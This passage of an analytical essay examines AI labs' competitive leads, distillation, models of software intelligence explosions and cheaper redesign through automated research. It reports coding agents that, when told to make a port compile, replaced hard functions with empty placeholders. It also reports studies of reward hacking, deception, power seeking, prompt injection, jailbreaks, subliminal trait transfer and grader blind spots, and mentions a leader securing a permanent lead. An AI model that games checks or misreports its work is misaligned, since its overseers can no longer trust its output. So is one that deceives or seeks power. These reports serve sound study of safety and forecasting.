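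The defences may also weaken. Resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. When a developer uses Claude for programming, its actions, such as editing a file or running a test, remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A follower can learn from those actions and check the resulting code by running it. Coding is therefore the hardest ability to protect, and it is also where Chinese models are closest to the leading ones.

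If distillation shortens Chinese models' lag by six months and the defences against it keep working, the lag should grow towards a year or more during 2027. If it stays at seven months without distillation, Beren and Chan will have been right.

### Whether few competitors means little turnover

Suppose two companies each release a model every three months, six weeks apart, and both improve by 14 points a year. If they are equally good, every release beats the other company's latest model by about 1.75 points, and the lead changes hands eight times a year. The lead changes just as often if one company's work is a month behind the other's. But if it is two months behind, the lead never changes hands, because its new models never catch up with the other's latest one.

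Real companies release models at irregular intervals and improve in jumps, so the cut-off is less sharp. Still, two well-matched companies can produce more changes of leader than ten unequal ones. A developer seven months behind would need an exceptionally large jump to take the lead. Chinese developers have never held the record, so their absence wouldn't directly have changed the count of leaders so far. Leadership turnover depends on whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stay within a month or two of one another.

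Compute is a poor guide to which of the leading companies is ahead. By IFP's formula, a company with one and a half times its rival's compute should be about two months ahead, and the gaps in compute between the leading companies are larger than that. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is close to three times Anthropic's annualized spending from the first half of the year, which by the formula would put Anthropic nearly five months behind. But Anthropic led Epoch's index from June to September. Google, which probably has the most compute, held the record for only 39 days between February 2024 and November 2026. These companies divide their compute differently among research, customers and other products, and some have made better choices. A 16-fold difference in compute seems to outweigh these factors, but a threefold difference doesn't.

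Concentration among the leaders is therefore compatible with rapid leadership turnover for as long as the gaps in compute stay modest.

Design turnover is more vulnerable, because fewer companies try fewer designs. Suppose each company has a one in ten chance each year of seriously trying a basic design that differs from everyone else's. The chance that at least one company does so in a given year is 65% with ten companies and 27% with three. If six of the ten build on models made by the other four, the chance is only 34%, about the same as with four companies.

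Smaller developers may be more willing to take such risks. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes them to try ambitious ideas for saving it, while a frontier company stands to lose much more if a huge training run fails. DeepSeek, for example, devised a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute and a form of attention (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) that uses less memory. But these are improvements to the existing design. The largest changes, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which could afford to test them at scale.

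The copying that keeps followers close to the leaders also makes models more alike. A model trained on another's answers may learn its faults along with its skills. CNAS points out that gains from distillation can pass from one Chinese developer to the next. If faults spread the same way, replacing a leading model with a follower's wouldn't remove them.

Leading companies can use outsiders' ideas only if the outsiders publish them, and some outsiders have become less open. Alibaba, which built its reputation on open-weight models, has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed.

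## Automated AI research as a source of growing leads

Copying has kept followers within months of the leading AI companies, but it may not keep them that close once AI systems do most of the research. A company whose AI could do the work of its researchers would have far more researchers than it could hire. These AI researchers would improve its software, meaning its algorithms, training data, post-training and everything else apart from the chips. Better software would give the company better AI researchers, who would improve the software faster. A rival that reached the same point a few months later would be far behind and improving more slowly, and on this argument it would never catch up.

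*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and six raised the concentration of power. One of the six, who had left a leading AI company, expected a "winner-take-all" contest that would give the first company permanent control over the future of AI. The interviewers invited 182 people and didn't choose them at random, so the numbers are poor evidence of how common such views are.

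The argument runs together two claims, that AI progress will accelerate and that the leader's advantage will grow.

### Returns to research effort

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain acceleration with an imaginary company that has a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the company has learned to run its AI on half the compute, so the same chips now hold two AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, and the next doubling of efficiency takes more papers. What happens next depends on how many more:

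| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

When the number of papers triples, progress keeps slowing down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. When it rises by half, progress keeps speeding up, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, but no real chip can become infinitely useful, so in practice progress would speed up until it came near some limit.

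The quantity that separates the two cases is r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Let S be software efficiency and R the cumulative effort, and set both to 1 at the moment when AI takes over the research. Then

S = R^r

To double S, the company must multiply R by 2^(1/r). It has twice as many AI researchers as for the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, at r = 1 they all take the same time, and at r = 3 each takes 37% less time. In the example with papers, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

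### Two identical companies

With compute fixed, the number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to S, so research effort accumulates at rate S. With a suitable unit of time,

dR/dt = S = R^r

If r is 1, the solution is ordinary exponential growth, and R and S both equal e^t. For any other value, R = [1 − (r − 1)t]^(−1/(r − 1)). When r is 2, this gives

R = 1/(1 − t) and S = 1/(1 − t)²

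so S becomes infinite at t = 1.

Now add a second company that is identical but a fixed time L behind. Whatever the leader can do today, the follower can do L later, so the time lead never changes, whatever r is. The capability lead is S(t)/S(t − L), which is how much the leader's software has improved during the last L. If improvement is speeding up, that number grows. For r = 2 it is [(1 − t + L)/(1 − t)]². With a lag of 0.1, the leader's software is better than the follower's by these factors:

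| Time since the leader automated its research | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.105 | 1.042 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 1.105 | 1.036 |
| 0.99 | 121 | 1.105 | 1.035 |

The capability lead grows without limit if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and shrinks toward zero if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling after automation takes a month. At r = 2, the explosion would take about three and a half months, and a lag of a tenth of that time would be about ten days. When 90% of that time had passed, the leader's software would be 15 times better than that of a follower a month behind. At r = 0.7, a follower a month behind would start with software half as good as the leader's. By the time a doubling took 100 days, the leader's software would be only 1.2 times better.

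The model doesn't show that the leader pulls away for good, because software must eventually reach some limit. When the leader reaches it, it has to stop, and the follower draws level L later. Even at r = 2, the follower falls far behind for a short time and then catches up. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that time to secure it, for instance by stopping the follower from continuing.

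Leadership turnover could still end even if the time lead stayed the same. In the earlier example of two companies that release models every three months, half a cycle apart, the lead kept changing hands as long as the follower was less than six weeks behind. If faster research led both companies to release a model every month, the follower would have to be less than two weeks behind for this to continue. A company a month behind could go from regularly taking the lead to never holding it, without having slowed down.

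### Unequal compute and leaked ideas

Real companies have different amounts of compute. Suppose the follower has c times the leader's compute, so it can run c times as many AI researchers with the same software. Its effort then accumulates at c·R^r, so it takes 1/c times as long as the leader to reach any given level. With half the compute it takes twice as long, so the time lead grows too. At r = 1, where identical companies kept a constant capability lead, the lead grows without limit. At r = 0.5 it levels off with the leader's software twice as good as the follower's.

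A follower with more compute can also overtake the leader. If it starts 0.1 later with 25% more compute, it catches up when 1.25(t − 0.1) = t, at t = 0.5, and stays ahead afterward, whatever the value of r. The gaps in compute between the leading companies are larger than 25%, so how much compute each one gives to research could easily matter more than which of them automates research first.

A leader might also turn better AI into more compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which more capable models earn more money, the money pays for more chips and data, and these make the models more capable. They consider it evident that this already happens within individual companies.

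Leaks reduce the lead. If the leader's ideas reach the follower after a delay shorter than L, that delay becomes the time lead. Halving the time lead from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the capability lead at t = 0.99 from 121 to 36. But when r is above 1, the capability lead still grows if the delay is fixed. To hold it at 1.44 in the r = 2 example, ideas would have to reach the follower within a fifth of the time remaining before t = 1, so the delay would have to keep shrinking. Staff who change jobs every few years can't carry ideas across that quickly, though spies might.

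Distillation is faster, but it needs access to the leader's model. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The usual reason for expecting companies to keep them private was that a public model would help competitors. Many also pointed out that compute is scarce, and one thought $100,000 of it might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. The main argument for public release was the need for revenue. A startup founder noted that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want growing revenue. A company that kept its best model private would protect its ideas but lose some of the income that pays for its chips.

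### Estimates of r

No company has fully automated its research, so researchers estimate r from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data are for image recognition, where Epoch estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also give Epoch's estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (1.6) and programs that solve logic problems (3.5), but consider these less relevant to today's AI.

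After allowing for improvements that such figures miss, they guess that r is now between 1 and 4. But those estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for constant compute. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming nobody acts to prevent it.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes the adjustments one at a time:

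| Reason for the adjustment | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training, prompting and added tools improve models further | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware with easy discoveries to make | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by about 2030 as researchers use up the easier ideas | 1.2 |

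The final estimate is just above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and several of the steps change it by more than its distance from 1. For the second row, Forethought had one source suggesting that r should rise by a factor of 1.7 and another suggesting 2.5, and it used 2. With everything else unchanged, the final figure would be 1.0 using 1.7 and 1.5 using 2.5.

Unlike the simple model, Forethought's also assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. It further assumes that researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and have to share compute, so doubling their number speeds up progress by only about 23%. Both assumptions weaken the acceleration. If we put Forethought's median values into its equations, the time per software doubling falls by at most about a quarter from the first doubling, then rises again.

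The initial jump in speed matters more than the later acceleration. Forethought assumes that software now doubles every three months and that full automation would make progress about eight times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. A doubling would then take 11 days. Before automation, a company a month behind has software about 1.3 times worse than the leader's. If it is still a month behind once both companies have automated their research, its software is about six times worse. The later acceleration raises that to about 11 times at most.

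A capability lead could grow a great deal even with r below 1, because AI progress would suddenly speed up. The lead would then shrink as progress slowed. The factor of eight is based largely on guesswork and on a handful of AI researchers' estimates of the speed-up, which ranged from 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole.

AI could improve chip design and chip manufacturing as well as software. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that r is around 1 for software and comfortably above 1 for chip design. They are even more confident that it is above 1 for chip manufacturing once robots can build the factories. They argue that these values can be added together, and think progress is about 50% likely to accelerate from software alone and about 90% likely with all three. But most AI companies buy chips from the same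 few suppliers, so better chips would probably speed up the whole industry more than they would widen the gap between two companies.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. The leading companies already use far more compute for experiments than for the final training runs of the models they release. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

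We can work out how much this might matter with a standard economic formula. Suppose

research effort = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

Each input's exponent is its share of spending. An exponent of one third for labour matches an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, of researchers' pay as a share of the cost of developing models. With that exponent, eight times as much labour with the same compute only doubles research effort, and a software improvement that would have doubled effort if labour were the only input raises it by 26%.

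This could change the answer completely. Forethought cut r by a quarter, from 4 to 3, to allow for compute that stops growing. If labour and compute had grown equally fast in the past, the formula would justify a cut of two-thirds, to 1.3, and Forethought's two remaining adjustments would then bring r to about 0.5. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies' growing compute has not let them run more of these because the biggest runs have grown too. It adds that post-training experiments need much less compute.

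Eth and Davidson give other reasons to think that the limit is soft:

- As software improves, a company can run the same experiment on fewer chips.
- OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can stand in for some large ones.
- AI researchers with plenty of time could catch bugs before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

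They also consider how long it takes to train a new model. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. They conclude that training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as each run can be shorter than the last.

The formula might also be too generous, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. If some experiments are indispensable, no number of AI researchers can make up for the compute needed to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure how far labour and compute can replace each other.

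They propose an experiment to settle it, in which an AI company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress. They also suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both would be cheaper still. Suppose a manager expects to make twice the progress with both. Expecting 26% more progress from doubling the researchers alone would match the formula above, while expecting 41% more would mean that labour and compute count equally. But the managers would be guessing, and they have never run a team with a thousand times as many researchers.

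Compute's importance also affects who gains a lead. In the formula, a company that doubles its chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so its research effort doubles. If it instead doubles the quality of its software, its research effort rises by 26%. The more strongly experiments limit progress, the more the lead will go to the company with the most chips for research, and the less it will matter who automated first.

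### How far automation had gone in 2026

AI companies now publish a good deal about how much of their research AI does, nearly all of it about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. It adds that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without help, and that this may never happen. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures:

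| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' estimates of AI's effect on their productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey |
| Productivity gain given with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about eightfold | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Optimisation problems, against people given 8 to 40 hours | AI models usually win | Companies' reports on their own models |
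| Complex debugging | AI models usually fail | Companies' reports on their own models |

None of these measures research progress. Engineers who use AI may write longer code, and people can be wrong about how much faster they work. A fourfold gain in one person's productivity needn't mean fourfold progress if that person then waits for an experiment to finish. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before is closer to what we want to know, but growing compute also contributed to the speedup.

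Cunningham and colleagues try to turn the evidence into a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

1. The return to research, which is how fast software improves divided by how fast research inputs grow. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. How much one extra point on Epoch's index raises research productivity. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put this at about 9%.
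3. How many points a model gains when training becomes e (about 2.7) times as efficient. Epoch's data suggest about 6.5.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The product is currently 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. If the other two numbers stayed the same, the second would have to rise from 9% to about 15% for the product to reach 1. They conclude that AI research is not yet accelerating itself in this sense, but that the effect seems to be getting stronger.

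The result is very sensitive to the first number. The paper uses an estimate that software for the main training run improves threefold a year, but it also cites an estimate of tenfold a year for all parts of training together. If the tenfold estimate is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1, the product is about 1.2, and AI research has already passed the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors called the calculation very loose and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

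Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to developing AI, but that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential, because adding more AI agents and compute to a problem produces more waste and repetition. This is a claim about r, though the essay does not estimate its value.

Acceleration might also stop early because AI helps with only some of the work, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before. A leader that automated this work first could gain at most a twofold advantage, which would disappear when rivals automated the same work. This kind of boost is most likely for tasks with results that a computer can check quickly, such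 as making code run faster. It is harder to check whether a new type of network is better, so inventing one is harder to automate.

### What happens when companies exchange results

So far, r has described a company working alone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several laboratories that learn from one another. For each laboratory he defines a number, much like the reproduction number of a disease, that compares how much an AI improvement helps produce further improvements with how much harder those have become. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1, so the threshold plays the same role as r = 1.

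Exchange between laboratories can push them over the threshold together even when none would cross it alone. Suppose there are two equal laboratories, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 of an improvement there in the next cycle and 0.4 at the other. The effects of an improvement would fade at either laboratory alone, but with exchange, one improvement leads to a total of 1.1 in the next cycle, then 1.21, and so on.

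Burtsev simulates three arrangements of laboratories. He marks "AGI" and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) at 50% and 80% of the way to an upper limit on capability:

| Arrangement | Exchange | Research effort | Delay before an improvement helps research | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Weak | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
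| Global competition between blocs | Uneven | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In Burtsev's model, the open ecosystem moves from AGI to ASI in less than half the time the closed laboratories need, although it puts in less effort and its improvements take longer to feed back into research. Burtsev chose all the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the resulting timelines aren't forecasts. He also varied several inputs at once, so we can't attribute the difference to exchange alone.

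By the same mathematics, the total number of improvements can grow while one laboratory's lead shrinks. In the example with 0.7 and 0.4, if the first laboratory starts with one improvement and the second with none, they have 0.7 and 0.4 after one cycle, a gap of 0.3, and 0.65 and 0.56 after two, a gap of 0.09. The total grows by 10% a cycle while the gap shrinks by 70%. For two equal laboratories, the total grows if the two numbers add up to more than 1, but the gap grows only if the first number exceeds the second by more than 1.

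| Effect on the same laboratory | Effect on the other | Growth of the total per cycle | Change in the gap per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | Up 10% | Up 10% |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | Up 15% | Up 5% |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | Up 30% | Down 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Up 10% | Down 70% |

An intelligence explosion can therefore happen without any company pulling away, provided enough of each company's results reach the others. Burtsev also finds that the delay before an improvement feeds back into research limits how fast its effects can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year delay, the effects take at least about ten months to double, however much effort a laboratory puts in.

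A leader that shares less slows the whole industry a little and makes its own lead more likely to last. OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against distillation reduce sharing in this way. Keeping the best models for internal use would too, and half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expect this to happen. Either practice could turn a shrinking lead into a growing one without any change in r.

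## Automated AI research as a source of cheaper redesign

Automated AI researchers might widen a leader's advantage, but they might also make it easier to abandon an old design. When a company changes how it builds its systems, engineers have to rewrite code, adapt it to the chips, train new models and test everything again. If AI does most of this work, companies can replace designs they would otherwise have kept, so turnover should rise.

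Three recent cases bear on this. They concern a programming language, a make of chip and methods of safety training.

### Bun's change of language

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes when it translates source code into a form the computer can run.

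By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to move it to Rust, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. He would never have done it on those terms, but in May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes spending about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, which they turned into a written guide. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files, then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated each piece, and two others, which had not seen its reasoning, looked for mistakes. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by every failing test. Bun's tests are written in a third language, so Sumner could run the same tests, with over a million individual checks, on both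 versions.

The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, which Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, compares to one software engineer's annual salary at a mid-tier company. That is perhaps a third of what three engineers would have cost for a year, and the port took about a thirtieth of the time. The time saved mattered more, because the prospect of a year without improvements had ruled out the project.

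Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used, so he has reason to present the port favourably. But he lists 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. One came from a Rust command that looks like its Zig equivalent but is left out of the finished program, which meant a necessary step was left out too. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy.

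Sumner changed the language but deliberately kept the design, because he wanted Rust code that looked like translated Zig so that his team could still understand it. The old program and its tests also specified exactly what the new one had to do. Gergely thinks that such a port needs very thorough tests, a motivated engineer who knows the code well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well the port will work.

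Even with those tests, the agents took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, and he had to tell the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. A company that wants to replace the transformer has no old program to copy and no tests that define success in advance, so it has to train the new network to find out how well it works.

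### DeepSeek's change of chips

Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Huawei has its own platform, CANN, for its Ascend chips. DeepSeek can't buy all the Nvidia chips it needs, so it has a strong reason to switch.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. One multiplies the large tables of numbers that make up a model, and another moves data between chips. The first uses the same commands as the Nvidia version, so developers can move to Ascend without learning new ones. In December, DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).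 In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

Training a model on new chips is harder than running one. Huawei says its chips partly trained V4-Flash, one of DeepSeek's smaller models, and a team led by Huawei claims to have post-trained much larger ones. Tom's Hardware points out that this doesn't show the chips can handle a frontier model's main training run. DeepSeek had reportedly failed to complete any training run for an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. Better porting tools would help with the software gaps but do little about the chips themselves. At low precision, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion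 operations a second, against 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

Neither company seems to have said that AI did the porting, so the case is better evidence of what a change of chips requires than of how much work AI saves. EyeShenzhen (2026) reported a claim that an automated tool called KernelCAT can take a DeepSeek model that reads text from images and get it running on Ascend in the time it takes to finish a cup of coffee. The claim is promotional and concerns running a finished model, and nobody seems to have checked it independently.

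If AI learns to port software between chips cheaply, long chip contracts will do less to keep AI companies on their current software. But the contracts will still discourage designs that the chips run badly, such as spiking networks.

### Automated alignment researchers

Replacing a safety method is closer to the kind of redesign that matters for the optimistic argument. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could invent post-training methods that remove known faults. They chose ten faults and, for each, a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

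Four agents first surveyed the published research on the fault. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the outcome on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. The score for each benchmark was

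share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model improves from 0.4 to 0.7 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability. The best methods closed these shares of the gap:

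| Fault | What the model does | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect its answer | 60% |
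| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

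Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour to run compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

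In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full safety training. An AI system can therefore replace much of a safety method in days, at least where an audit can measure the result.

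The last condition excludes some of the worst cases, because agents can't improve a score for a fault that nobody has thought to measure or that is too rare to show up in tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive the heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks that frontier models go through. They also expect harder faults to appear only in work that lasts days, where an agent could not try 150 methods in a weekend. An earlier paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), found that agents outperformed people on a more open research problem, but that problem also had a clear score.

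The agents were much better at improving methods than at finding unusual ones. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly direct preference optimisation. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents found more original ones that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the wider audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Automated researchers can apparently produce more varied methods, but only if companies ask for them.

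### Why companies might not use cheaper redesign

A company will replace a design only if the gain is worth the cost, and engineering is only part of that cost. Cheaper code also creates new work. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites a study that found some 485,000 problems in about 304,000 AI-written changes to public software projects. Most were signs of poor structure rather than errors, and about a quarter remained in the latest version of the code. In another study it cites, agents that wrote software together used 59% of their tokens reviewing code.

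Compute for testing may be a tighter limit. The safety agents could try a method in half an hour on one GPU, but a new type of network also needs tests close to full size, and automating the engineering does not make those tests smaller.

Competitors will also keep improving while a company changes its design. If a redesign interrupts a company's progress,

gain needed to break even = length of the interruption × speed of the frontier

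At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month interruption would put a company seven points behind, so the new design would have to be at least that much better. If AI cut the interruption to 11 days, as with Bun, a gain of less than half a point would be enough. But if AI also doubled the frontier's pace to 28 points a year, and large tests still made the interruption last four months, the company would need a gain of more than nine points. Redesign would then be harder to justify, even though it took less time.

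Rich companies can reduce this problem by developing a new design alongside the old one. They then have to decide how much research to devote to the new one, and AI may tilt that choice strongly toward one design. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that AI could help science move on from entrenched approaches, because an AI system has no career to protect and hasn't spent years mastering one of them. But he also warns that AI could entrench them further. If people use AI mainly to speed up work within the current approach, that approach becomes more productive and abandoning it means giving up more. His essay is about science in general and offers no measurements, but we can work out when each effect would outweigh the other.

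Suppose that every doubling of the research done on a design improves it by the same amount. People have done 100 units of research on the transformer and one unit on some alternative, so the transformer is 6.6 doublings ahead. AI then does another 1,000 units:

| Share of the new research that goes to the alternative | Transformer's lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 doublings |
| 1% | 6.6 doublings |
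| 0.2% | 8.5 doublings |

The alternative gains ground if its share of new research is larger than its share of past research. If it is better in principle by an amount worth five doublings, it overtakes the transformer only in the first row. Automated research could therefore speed up or delay the transformer's replacement, depending on how a company allocates a few percentage points of its research budget. Without direction, the safety agents put nearly all their effort into the approach that already dominated the literature.

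Redesign is most likely to become routine where tests are cheap and the company loses nothing by switching, as with ordinary software and post-training to fix faults that benchmarks can measure. Safety fixes that don't make a model more capable will have to cost almost nothing to become routine, and fixes for measurable faults may soon cost that little.

### Traits that pass from one model to the next

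Cheaper redesign also gives AI systems a larger role in building their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that frontier models already contribute to this work. They can write code, produce training data or grade the new model's outputs, and each of these can pass on a trait that remains after the older model is replaced.

Claude translated Bun, for example, and later Claude models do much of their programming through Claude Code, which runs on the translated version. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 chose the examples that shaped the new model's behaviour. Graders may be the most worrying route, because a grader that fails to recognise a fault will approve it in every model it judges. If the company then trains the next grader on the old one's judgements, the blind spot can persist even after both graders are replaced.

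In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested directly whether one model's traits can pass to another through training data. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke a strict format and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although the data never mentioned animals. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

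The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different underlying networks. It did appear between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began training from the same initial parameters. So a company can probably block this hidden route by starting a new main training run from scratch, but not by repeating post-training on the same network. Frequent releases often just repeat post-training, so models can replace one another quickly while the route stays open. A new main run doesn't block the visible routes. If a company trains a new model on an old model's flattering answers, the new model will learn to flatter even if its underlying network is different.

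How long an inherited trait lasts depends on how much of it survives each generation. After five generations, 3% is left if half survives each time, and 77% is left if 95% survives. Nobody seems to have published a survival rate for traits in commercial models. Rapid turnover would remove a weakly inherited trait sooner, because there would be more generations in a year, but it would make little difference to a trait that is passed on almost whole.

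Companies can also deliberately interrupt inheritance. Chen and colleagues barred their agents from training the small models on answers from the agents themselves or from any stronger model. Most of the methods instead used the small model's own answers, which avoids copying another model's faults but can entrench the small model's existing ones. They cite a finding that training a model to answer consistently can reinforce misaligned tendencies it already has.

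### Whether choices about AI character last

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines an AI system's character as the stable dispositions that shape how it handles ethically significant situations. The definition covers the instructions and filters around a model as well as its parameters. The paper's main example is whether AI systems should follow instructions except in rare cases or act on a fuller ethical understanding of their own.

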